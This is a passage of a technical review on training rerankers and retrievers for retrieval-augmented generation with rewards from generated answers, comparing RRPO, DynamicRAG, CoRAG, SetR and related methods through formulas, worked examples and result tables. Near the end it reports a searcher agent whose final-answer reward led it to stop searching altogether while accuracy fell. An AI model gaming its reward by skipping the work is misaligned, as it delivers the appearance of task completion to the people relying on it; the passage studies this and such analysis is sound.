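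Reinforcement learning sometimes barely changes ranking quality. In *RE³RANK*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) train one model to write reasoning about the candidates and a second to score the candidates from that reasoning. They tried reinforcement learning on the first model, with the nDCG@10 of the resulting ranking as the reward. The average nDCG@10 went from 81.83 to 81.77 with GRPO and to 81.90 with PPO, an older algorithm. Backpropagating the ranking loss through both models gave 82.23. One obstacle was that in 73% of the groups, all eight samples earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero. Keeping only the harder prompts reduced that share to 18%, but the reward still did not rise during training.

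*QReason* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites queries for a reranker, and also computes its rewards from nDCG@10 and labelled passages. None of the four methods' rewards depends on a generated answer, so all four still reward the model for ranking a labelled passage first when that passage misleads the generator.

### How RRPO chooses passages

RRPO (ReRanking Preference Optimization) trains a reranker with a reward based on the generator's answers. Wu and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their main experiments train gte, an existing reranker with about 0.3 billion parameters, and keep the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, fixed. Each training question comes with 100 candidates retrieved by BM25 and a reference answer.

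The reranker scores every candidate once, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_{100}$. The program then draws passages one at a time without putting any back. If it has already drawn passages $c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}$, it draws $c_t$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(c_t\mid s_t)=\frac{p_{c_t}}{1-\sum_{l=1}^{t-1}p_{c_l}}$$

where the state $s_t$ is the set of passages still available. In the tablespoon example, the chance of drawing the table and then the guide is $0.26\times 0.70/0.74$, or about 0.25. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) uses the same formula to train a retriever.

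When the program draws a passage, the other passages keep their scores, and only the total it divides by changes. The reward depends on the whole combination of passages, but the reranker still scores each passage independently. After training, it sorts the candidates by score, so it can still select duplicates.

### The reward after each pick

After every draw, the generator answers the question from all the passages drawn so far. An episode of three draws thus produces three answers and three rewards:

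$$r_t=\text{EM}+\text{F1}+\text{Hit}$$

EM is exact match, and Hit is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the generated answer and −1 if it does not.

| Generated answer | Reference | EM | F1 | Hit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 tablespoons | 16 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| There are 16 tablespoons in a cup | 16 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 8 tablespoons | 16 tablespoons | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
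| 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The hit term makes the correct sentence in the third row score higher than the wrong quantity in the fourth. The reward still strongly favours short answers, since "16" scores more than twice as high as the full sentence. Wu and colleagues limit this effect by telling the generator to answer in a few words.

Training uses all three rewards, although the finished system uses only the answer from the full set of passages. The first passage affects every answer in the episode, so RRPO favours rankings that lead to good answers with any number of passages up to the chosen maximum.

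### The original reranker as the baseline

PPO, the algorithm that RRPO adapts, normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards and uses those predictions as the baseline. Wu and colleagues found this ineffective because their rewards jump between a few values, while a critic tends to predict smooth averages.

RRPO instead compares each episode with what the original reranker would have achieved. A frozen copy of that reranker, the reference policy, picks its highest-scoring passages for the same question. The generator answers from the top one, then the top two, then all three, and the reward of the $t$-th answer is the baseline $V_t$. This baseline doesn't require training another network, and a difficult question lowers it along with the reward.

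The advantage comes from a standard formula called generalised advantage estimation. It first computes a residual for each step and then adds up the residuals from that step onward:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{j=t}^{k}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\delta_j$$

Wu and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. Their printed sum stops at step $k-1$, which leaves the last advantage undefined, although their algorithm computes it. The version above uses the usual convention that the value after the last step, $V_{k+1}$, is zero, so $\delta_k=r_k-V_k$.

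### One episode, worked through

Suppose the program draws the conversion table, then the guide to spoons, then the recipe that mentions 8 tablespoons. The reference policy picks the guide, then the table, then a page about cup sizes. The reference answer is "16".

| Step | Passage drawn | Generator's answer | $r_t$ | Answer in the reference run | $V_t$ | $\delta_t$ | $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
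| 1 | Conversion table | 16 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 5.65 | 6.16 |
| 2 | Guide to spoons | 16 | 3 | 16 tablespoons | 1.67 | 4.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Recipe | 8 | −1 | 16 | 3 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

The first residual is $3+0.99\times1.67-(-1)=5.65$. The last is $-1+0-3=-4$, because the recipe misled the generator while the reference run ended with a correct answer. Working backwards with $\gamma\lambda=0.94$ gives a second advantage of $4.30-0.94\times4=0.54$ and a first advantage of $5.65+0.94\times0.54=6.16$. The table therefore has the largest advantage, while the recipe's is negative.

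RRPO then subtracts the average advantage over a window of recent episodes from each value and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.5, the three values become 2.06, −0.18 and −2.00. Training makes the table more likely to be drawn first and the recipe less likely to be drawn third, and it hardly changes the guide's chance of being drawn second.

The baseline $V_t$ is the reward of a single answer, whereas a critic would estimate the total of all remaining rewards. If the program had drawn exactly the reference policy's passages in this example, the advantages would therefore be 4.44, 2.97 and 0 rather than all zero. This surplus doesn't depend on which passages the program draws for that question, so it doesn't favour any of them on average. It does add noise, and the normalisation removes only part of that noise because the surplus differs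 between questions.

### What λ does

The parameter $\lambda$ is usually described as trading bias against variance. With $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$, which uses one observed reward and relies on $V$ to estimate everything later. This estimate has low variance but is biased if $V$ is inaccurate. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate includes all later rewards, which removes the bias from $V$ but adds the randomness of every later draw. Wu and colleagues reverse these effects, describing $\lambda=0$ as having low bias and high variance. This error in their explanation does not affect the formula, and their choice of 0.95 is close to the low-bias end.

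In RRPO, $\lambda$ mainly determines how much credit a passage gets for later answers, because $V$ does not depend on the passages drawn. For the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace, if the program draws the biography first, the generator fails until the program adds the description of Warsaw to the prompt. The biography gets 94% of the second reward with $\lambda=0.95$, but would get none of it with $\lambda=0$.

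### Limiting the size of each update

One lucky answer could push the reranker a long way in the wrong direction, so RRPO limits its updates in two ways. It maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\min\!\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\big)-\beta D_t\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the normalised advantage and $\rho_t$ is the passage's current probability divided by its probability when the program drew it. If the conversion table had a probability of 0.26 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once its probability passes 0.31. The reranker therefore gains nothing from a larger change until it has run new episodes.

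The paper is inconsistent about $\rho_t$. Its formula divides by the probability under the fixed reference policy, but its algorithm stores the probabilities from the time of the draw, as PPO normally does. Clipping against the reference would remove the incentive to raise a passage's probability more than 20% above its value in the original reranker, no matter how long training lasted.

The second limit, $D_t$, is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If $x$ is the passage's probability under the reference policy divided by its current probability, the penalty is $x-\log x-1$. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.43 when training has tripled the probability, and 0.90 when training has cut it to a third. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.1.

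### How much the answers improve

Wu and colleagues applied RRPO to four rerankers and tested them on HotpotQA and on AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions reworded so that each question has one clear answer. The table shows answer F1, multiplied by 100.

| Reranker | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, RRPO | AmbigNQ, original | AmbigNQ, RRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte | 41.23 | 43.22 | 48.55 | 49.67 |
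| jina | 40.65 | 42.16 | 45.53 | 46.20 |
| bge | 40.46 | 40.76 | 45.01 | 45.87 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 25.71 | 27.73 | 42.87 | 45.17 |

F1 rose in all eight cases, by between 0.3 and 2.3 points. For gte, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation of F1 across repeated training runs was only 0.12 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on AmbigNQ, and tests across questions gave $p<0.01$ on both datasets. The 0.3-point gain for bge on HotpotQA is much less certain.

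Using a reranker matters more than training it with RRPO. With BM25's order, F1 was 35.42 on HotpotQA and 32.18 on AmbigNQ, and the original gte model raised these scores by 5.8 and 16.4 points before any RRPO training. The choice of reranker can also matter more than the training. On AmbigNQ, jina after RRPO still scores more than 2 points lower than gte before it.

Qwen3's score on HotpotQA is suspiciously low, almost 10 points below that of BM25's order. When Yan and colleagues tested the same 0.6-billion-parameter reranker on HotpotQA, it improved a strong retriever's ranking from an nDCG@10 of 89.4 to 91.2. Wu and colleagues may have run the reranker in a way that did not suit it, in which case RRPO was partly correcting for a faulty set-up.

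The gains were smaller on harder questions. On MuSiQue, where BM25 often misses the evidence, F1 with one passage barely changed, from 16.33 to 16.35. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gain was 0.5 points with one passage, 0.1 with three and 1.1 with five.

RRPO also improved answers when the first stage was stronger. With Query2Doc, which expands the query with text from a language model, BM25's order alone reached an F1 of 41.78 on HotpotQA. The original gte reranker raised F1 only to 42.06, while the RRPO-trained version raised it to 44.10. This is one of the stronger results in the paper because ordinary reranking helped very little here.

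Wu and colleagues also report that gte trained with RRPO beats RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter listwise reranker, when the generator receives three passages. On AmbigNQ, however, the original gte model already scored about the same as RankZephyr (an exact match of 40.26 against 40.06), so that comparison is weak evidence of the training's effect.

### Which parts of RRPO matter

To test the design, Wu and colleagues trained gte on AmbigNQ with two simpler methods. One treats the whole selection as a single choice with a single reward. The other is standard PPO with a critic.

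| Training | F1 on AmbigNQ |
|---|---|
| None (original gte) | 48.55 |
| PPO with a critic | 48.97 |
| One reward for the whole selection | 49.06 |
| RRPO | 49.67 |

Each of the two simpler methods gives about 40% of RRPO's gain, and the rest seems to come from the step-by-step rewards and the reference baseline. With three passages in the prompt, both methods had a slightly lower exact match than the untrained reranker. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two components, since the critic version changes only the baseline while the other version changes how the rewards are assigned.

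The paper labels these scores as results for one passage, but they are identical to the AmbigNQ scores in the main comparison, which it says used five. One passage is more plausible, because exact match was about 36% in these results and about 40% with three passages, and it would be odd for exact match to fall from three passages to five.

The number of passages in each training episode had less effect. On HotpotQA, training with one, three or five passages per episode improved on the original reranker in every case, and three worked best. Training can't reward combinations of passages when each episode has only one. Wu and colleagues suggest that using five adds noise and spreads the generator's attention over more passages.

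A reranker trained with only one prompt could learn that prompt's quirks, much as random passages once compensated for a badly worded prompt. RRPO shows little sign of this. It gained 1.83 and 1.95 points on HotpotQA with two other prompt templates, compared with 1.99 with the template used in training.

### Does the training carry over to other generators?

Wu and colleagues trained one version of gte with answers from Qwen2.5-3B and another with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then tested both with three generators. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA.

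| Generator at test time | Original gte | Trained with the 3B model | Trained with the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.69 | 31.56 | 31.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.23 | 42.65 | 43.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.62 | 45.99 | 46.37 |

The 41.23 comes from the paper's main results. The transfer results list 31.94 for the same system, which is probably a copying error because the same number also appears for the 3B generator.

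A reranker trained with one model's answers keeps most of its benefit when used with another model. The reranker trained with the 7B model improved the 14B model's F1 by 1.75 points, compared with 1.99 for the 7B model. It also helped the 3B model slightly more than a reranker trained with the 3B model's own answers did. Wu and colleagues also report gains for Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, though none of these is a current model.

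This seems to contradict the swap test by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, in which passages chosen for one generator helped the others less. But much of that effect came from prompts that contained no passages because the first generator could answer without them, whereas RRPO always fills the passage budget. RRPO also compares selections for the same question, so if the generator answers correctly whichever passages it reads, the rewards are equal and no passage is favored on average. The remaining training signal reflects which passages state an answer clearly and which ones mislead, and this is likely to be similar for most generators. A small reranker that sees only a question and a passage would also struggle to learn which facts Qwen lacks.

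Training with the 7B model worked slightly better, which also fits the second swap test, where most generators did better with passages selected by a larger model. A weaker generator fails more often for reasons unrelated to the passages, so its rewards are noisier.

Rerankers trained on relevance labels also transfer between generators, so transfer alone does not show that RRPO taught the reranker usefulness instead of better relevance. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna answer questions about long conversations using the three highest-ranked chunks. Rerankers trained on relevance labels raised F1 by 16.5 to 18.8 points over the retriever's order, and switching generators changed the F1 of any given ranking by at most 2.1 points. RRPO may have taught gte mostly to recognise the kind of evidence that HotpotQA questions need. A reranker trained on relevance labels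 for the same questions would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues did not include one.

### The same algorithm with different rewards

A more direct test keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for a retriever in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*. They trained only the model that turns a question into a vector, and kept the stored passage vectors and the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, fixed. For each training question, they sampled several slightly altered versions of its vector and retrieved ten passages with each. The baseline for each vector is the average reward of the others.

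They trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with three rewards: nDCG@10 from relevance labels, answer F1, and the average of the two. They also trained a version with InfoNCE, the usual supervised loss. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Answer F1 | Exact match (%) | Questions with an answer-bearing passage in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.76 | 32.30 | 55.87 |
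| InfoNCE on relevance labels | 39.56 | 31.18 | 51.74 |
| Reinforcement, nDCG reward | 40.80 | 32.32 | 56.34 |
| Reinforcement, F1 reward | 40.86 | 32.33 | 56.66 |
| Reinforcement, both rewards | 41.10 | 32.96 | 56.38 |

Replacing relevance with answer quality as the reward raised F1 by 0.06 points. Each version had only one training run, so this difference could easily be noise. On the two datasets used in training, all three rewards improved F1 by about 1 point and again differed by less than 0.1. Liu and colleagues say answer feedback captures something beyond relevance, but their results support that only weakly.

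The gap between InfoNCE and reinforcement learning with the nDCG reward is 1.24 points, about 20 times as large, even though both learn from relevance labels. Part of this gap probably arises because the reinforcement learning versions searched the full collection for passages during training, while InfoNCE used a fixed pool of candidates.

The result may not apply fully to rerankers, because careful selection matters less when a prompt holds ten passages than when it holds three, and the retriever was already well trained. The result still weakens the case that the answer-based reward produces the gains in studies such as RRPO, which changed the algorithm and the reward at the same time.

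### Other designs

*R³* (2017), which predates current language models, used reinforcement learning to train a ranker together with a model that extracted answers from passages. Later systems differ mainly in how they divide the credit for an answer among the passages.

CoRAG, the system that Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, describe, turns answers back into labels. It trains a bge reranker and a Llama 3 generator on the same reward, which is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For each passage, it records the share $\bar{l}$ of past attempts that succeeded with that passage in the prompt. It then draws a temporary label that is positive with probability

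$$p=\alpha+(1-2\alpha)\,\bar{l}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a passage that succeeded in three of four attempts gets a positive label 70% of the time. A passage that always failed still gets one 10% of the time, because its early failures may have been bad luck. The reranker then learns to score each positive passage at least 1 point above each negative one.

Song, Long and Chang derive their training method from GRPO but acknowledge that the two are not strictly equivalent. In practice, the reranker learns from a supervised pairwise loss whose labels change as training proceeds. They also train with one passage per prompt, so each success or failure can be attributed to a single passage. As a result, the reranker cannot learn from combinations of passages, even though the finished system uses three or seven.

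*Preview-Guided Memory* (2026), a system for long documents, rewards whole sets of chunks. It first trains a selector on annotated supporting facts. Then it draws several sets for each question, has the generator answer from each, and favours the sets that do better than the others. As in RRPO, the reward includes a comparison with a fixed alternative, which here is reading the whole document. A set is penalised if it leads to a wrong answer where full reading gives a right one. The reward also includes coverage of the annotated evidence, and the system keeps the supervised loss on that evidence.

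*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal differently. It rewards its selector most for sets of passages from which the generator answers correctly about half the time, and adds a separate reward for relevance. Passages that make the answer obvious therefore receive a lower reward than passages that make it difficult but possible. This makes sense because the generator later trains on the selected passages, but it would be a poor goal for a reranker serving a fixed generator.

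## What changes when the reranker picks a set, or the generator is trained with it?

RRPO trains a reranker using the generator's answers, but the trained reranker still scores each passage separately, and the generator stays fixed. In other methods, the reranker reads all the candidates together and chooses a set, the developer trains the generator too, or both. Set selection has improved answers even without any reward for answer quality. When developers have trained both models, most of the measured gain has come from training the generator.

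### Why separate scores can miss the best set

To answer the earlier question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace, a generator with no prior knowledge needs both a biography that names Warsaw and a description of Warsaw that mentions the Vistula. Suppose the generator can take only two passages, and a pointwise reranker gives every biography the score $b$ and every description the score $d$.

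| Candidate pool | Top two if $b>d$ | Top two if $d>b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two biographies, one description | biography, biography | description, biography |
| One biography, two descriptions | biography, description | description, description |

Whichever score is higher, the reranker fails on one of the pools. More training can't fix this, because a pointwise reranker scores each passage using only the question and that passage, while the right choice depends on the other passages in the pool.

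Testing every set would take too long, since 20 candidates form 15,504 sets of five. Adding the most helpful passage at each step can also fail, because no passage in the Curie example helps by itself.

A language model that reads all the candidates at once could recognise that the description completes the biography. Listwise rerankers also read the candidates together, but training on relevance labels does little to make them prefer the description to a second biography. Because nDCG has the same weakness, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) introduces a benchmark that evaluates whole sets of documents.

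### Selecting a set instead of sorting a list

*Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector called SetR. It lists the facts a question requires, looks for passages that supply each one, and outputs a subset of any size. To create the training data, GPT-4o did this for 40,000 MS MARCO questions with 20 candidate passages each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to copy GPT-4o's reasoning and selections, so the training signal contains no generated answers.

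In the table, a BGE retriever supplies the candidates and Llama 3.1-8B generates the answers. The last column is accuracy on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, and the other scores are exact match. The retrained RankZephyr uses the same base model and teacher as SetR.

| Method | Passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order | 5 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 7.4 | 41.8 |
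| RankZephyr, original | 5 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 8.0 | 41.6 |
| RankZephyr, retrained | 5 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 8.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o, ranking | 5 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 45.7 |
| SetR without reasoning | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
| SetR | 2.9 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 47.1 |

SetR beat the original RankZephyr on all four datasets, but roughly half of that lead comes from the newer base model and teacher. The rest, 1.6 to 3.2 points depending on the dataset, comes from selecting passages instead of ranking them. Some of that gain may come from shorter prompts, since the rankers gave the generator five passages and SetR only about three. Lee and colleagues found that adding passages often made answers worse.

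SetR's written reasoning contributed little. On HotpotQA, SetR generated 317 tokens per question with reasoning and 11 without, and exact match was the same.

On MultiHopRAG, SetR's selections led to better answers than GPT-4o's ranking, even though GPT-4o scored higher on the ranking measure nDCG@10 (0.763 against 0.726). SetR's selections had higher precision (0.227 against 0.180) and slightly higher recall.

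### Letting answers decide how many passages to use

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicRAG*, train a selector on the generator's answers. Their reranker reads up to 45 candidates and writes the numbers of those it wants, in order, up to a limit of 15. It first learns to copy selections based on an expert model's scores. In a second stage, it samples several selections for each question and the generator answers from each. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of five parts:

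- exact match with the reference answer
- similarity in meaning to the reference
- word overlap with the reference
- a bonus for brevity, equal to 1 divided by 1 plus the answer's length
- a score from a language model acting as judge.

The program keeps the selection with the highest reward, $\tau^+$, and the one with the lowest, $\tau^-$. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

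$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the reranker writes a given selection, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. The loss falls as the better selection becomes more likely relative to the worse one. DPO needs no baseline or critic, but it ignores how much the two rewards differ, so a pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 counts as much as a pair with 0.51 and 0.50.

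After this stage, the reranker tended to choose 12 to 14 passages instead of 14 or 15. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the brevity bonus, but their formula measures the length of the answer, not the number of passages, so the cause is uncertain.

The next table gives exact match with Llama 3 8B. ASQA is a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | ASQA |
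|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator alone | 39.1 | 31.5 | 46.8 |
| DynamicRAG, first stage only | 44.6 | 29.6 | 45.5 |
| DynamicRAG | 48.4 | 36.7 | 56.3 |

The second stage added 3.8 to 10.8 points. However, DynamicRAG normally uses one model for both reranking and answering, so training it to rerank may also have changed how it answers. Its lead over the fine-tuned generator may also come partly from being able to choose from 45 passages, while the baselines used the retriever's top ten.

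Wu and colleagues report an exact match of 30.03 for RRPO on HotpotQA, against 29.40 for DynamicRAG. The DynamicRAG score is from Llama 2 7B, an older model than the Qwen2.5-7B that RRPO used, and DynamicRAG reached 36.7 with Llama 3 8B. The two systems also use different retrievers, and only DynamicRAG fine-tunes its generator, so the 0.63-point difference does not show which training method is better. *Rethinking the Reranker* reran the released DynamicRAG model in its own pipeline and got 34.2 on HotpotQA, so a change of pipeline alone can move the score by more than 0.63 points.

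### One reward for two models

Training the reranker and the generator on the same reward creates a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which decision caused the result. Both models receive the same number, whichever of them made the mistake:

| Selected passages | Generator | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | misreads them | 0 |
| Lack the answer | answers from memory | 1 |

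In the first case, training pushes the reranker away from good passages, and in the second it reinforces a bad choice. These errors partly average out, because good passages lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do. But a rise in average reward during training could come from either the reranker or the generator.

CoRAG, which trains its reranker and generator with a shared reward, has this problem even though it uses one passage per prompt. Using one passage makes it clear which passage to credit, but not whether the reward is due to the passage or the generator. Song, Long and Chang trained a BGE reranker and Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 PopQA questions, then swapped each trained model for its original version. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

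| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained | original | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Original | trained | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| Trained | trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 | 70.8 |

The trained reranker added nothing on average with the original generator and 1.6 points with the trained generator. The reranker's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, so the reranker accounts for 0.8 of the 7.3 points gained and the generator for 6.5.

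This calculation covers only the finished models, and the reranker may also have helped during training. When Song, Long and Chang trained the generator alone, its average accuracy was 64.4. The jointly trained generator reached 69.2 even with the original reranker put back. This may be because the changing reranker exposed the generator to more varied passages, but the experiment doesn't test this.

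They suggest that the generator learned to cope with imperfect rankings, so a better reranker could help it less. Shuffling the passages lowered the trained generator's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but it lowered the original Llama's by only 0.2 points on PopQA and 1.0 on Natural Questions, so passage order mattered little even before training. When they paired the trained reranker with the generators of two other systems, results improved only marginally and sometimes got worse. RRPO's reranker, which was trained with a fixed generator, transferred to other generators much better.

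### Practising on evidence of medium difficulty

*Rethinking the Reranker* trains the two models in turns, so only one changes at a time. For each question, the selector proposes eight sets of five passages from 25 candidates, and the fixed generator answers ten times from each set. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ is the target share, the main part of the selector's reward is

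$$R=\min\left(\frac{\hat p}{c},\ \frac{1-\hat p}{1-c}\right),\qquad c=0.5$$

The selector gets a reward of 1 for a set that leads to five correct answers out of ten, 0.4 for one that leads to eight, and 0 for one that leads to ten. It also gets a smaller reward based on the passages' retrieval scores and a penalty for choosing more or fewer than five passages.

In the second stage, the generator trains on these sets with GRPO. Medium difficulty suits this stage because the generator would learn nothing from answers that were all correct or all wrong. Its reward is weighted 80% on answer accuracy and 20% on citing a suitable number of passages, ideally two. The two stages alternate three times. The finished system discards the selector, and the generator reads the retriever's top five passages.

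The selector is therefore a training aid, and the ablations give a fairly clear picture of its contribution. These are exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Set-up | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary RAG with a reranker | 40.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the generator | 42.7 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
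| Trained selector, original generator | 39.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Trained generator, no selector | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Full method | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Training the generator on ordinary retrieved passages gave 10.6 of the 12.6 points gained over ordinary RAG. The selector added the other 2.0 on average, but on HotpotQA it lowered the score by 3.1. (The paper's text gives 51.2 for the full method on Natural Questions, while its tables list 46.9.)

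A badly trained selector performed worse than using no selector. The average fell to 40.2 when training left out the reward for medium difficulty, and to 35.6 when it included the questions that are normally excluded for being too easy or too hard.

The trained selector still gained 5.2 points over ordinary RAG when paired with the original generator. This variant presumably used the selector at test time, since otherwise its scores would match ordinary RAG. The gain is surprising because the selector receives no reward when the generator always succeeds. A likely reason is that the generator initially failed on most questions, so moving its success rate towards one half usually meant raising it.

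### A reranker that writes notes for the generator

A reranker can also change what the generator reads. In *Verbal-R3* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the reranker gives each passage a score from 1 to 5 and writes a note on how it bears on the query. The generator receives the notes for the best three of 15 passages instead of the passages, and can search again before answering.

Only the generator learns from answers. The 3-billion-parameter reranker learns to reproduce scores and notes that gpt-oss-120b wrote for Natural Questions. The reranker then stays fixed while the generator trains with GRPO, which rewards correct answers in the right format. Park and colleagues compare the system with Search-R1, a search agent also trained with reinforcement learning, and with their own version that reranks but passes on the full documents. The table gives averages over seven question sets for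 3-billion-parameter generators. GPT-4.1 judged whether the retrieved text contained the key evidence.

| System | Exact match (%) | Key evidence retrieved (%) | Correct when evidence was retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.7 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| Reranking, full documents | 42.7 | 53.5 | 69.8 |
| Reranking and notes | 45.4 | 52.9 | 71.6 |

Reranking accounts for 4.0 points and the notes for 2.6. The notes seem to help the generator use evidence it already has, since they didn't increase the share of questions with key evidence.

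But the notes may also contain facts that the passages lack. gpt-oss-120b was prompted to fill logical gaps in the documents, so the smaller reranker may have learned to add facts from memory. The reference answer appeared in the generator's input for 69.1% of questions with notes and 66.7% with full documents, even though GPT-4.1 found key evidence slightly less often in the notes.

Park and colleagues also tested whether generators prefer text in their own style. When they had gpt-oss-120b paraphrase the passages for Search-R1, exact match fell from 38.8% to 37.8%. Notes from the same model raised it to 41.9%. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar wording is not the main reason generators fail on human gold passages, although the paraphrases may have lost some facts.

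### Rerankers for search agents

A search agent splits a question into steps, writes a query for each, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Its intermediate queries have no reference answers, and a passage can affect the final answer by changing which queries come next.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, deal with this by replaying part of the agent's work. They stop the agent at one query, retrieve 20 candidate passages, and run the agent from that point to a final answer once with each passage. Everything before that point is the same, so differences between the final answers can reflect the effect of the passage, although chance in the later steps also affects them. A second model rates each passage's relevance to the query from 0 to 100. A passage counts as positive only if the agent's final answer was correct and the passage scored at least 60 for relevance.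 The relevance threshold removes some passages that were followed by a correct answer only by chance.

This model is a retriever, but the same labels could train a reranker. Training alternates between the retriever and the agent, keeping one fixed while updating the other. Liu, Ma and colleagues report better answers and fewer searches than with existing retrievers on seven question sets. Producing the labels takes a lot of computation, because a question with three searches needs 60 continuations.

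*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) trains a reranker to predict how much an item will help an agent, but the items are records of how other agents carried out tasks. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, agents succeeded 64.3% of the time with its best reranker, 55.1% with ordinary similarity search and 47.1% without any records. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, none of the three rerankers had a higher success rate than similarity search, though the best one reduced the number of steps.

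RubricRanker, the model in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, is rewarded for the set of documents it selects rather than for the final answer, so the agent's later errors don't affect the reward. GPT-5.1 writes criteria for each query, such as which aspects the documents should cover and how reliable their sources should be, and weights each one from 1 to 5. It then scores the selected set on each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average. For example, a score of 0.8 with weight 5 and one of 0.5 with weight 2 would give a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

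The comparison includes Rank4Gen, a reranker trained on the quality of answers to ordinary RAG questions. The first column shows the average score on four benchmarks of long research answers, and the second shows average exact match on five sets of short questions.

| Reranker | Research tasks | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 34.3 |
| BGE, trained on relevance | 57.1 | 36.4 |
| SetR | 56.5 | 37.4 |
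| Rank4Gen | 57.5 | 38.2 |
| RubricRanker | 60.1 | 40.0 |

Rank4Gen beat the BGE reranker by 1.8 points on short questions but only 0.4 on research tasks, so what it learned from short answers seems to have transferred poorly to agents. Each research benchmark used only 100 or 200 questions, so small differences are unreliable. RubricRanker's largest lead over Rank4Gen, 58% against 52% on a set of web-browsing questions, amounts to 12 questions out of 200.

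Rewarding only the final answer can also go badly wrong. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a team of agents in which one, the searcher, trained on the reward for the final answer:

| Training step | Runs that produced an answer (%) | Runs without any search (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.8 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 49.9 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| 400 | 99.3 | 100 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 99.5 | 100 | 19.2 |

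The searcher stopped searching entirely between steps 300 and 400. Half of the runs at step 300 ended without an answer, so training may have reinforced the runs that skipped the search and finished. But about 52% of the answers produced at step 300 were correct, compared with 22% at step 400. The experiment doesn't show which training choice caused the collapse.

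## How much of the gain comes from the changed objective, and what does it cost?

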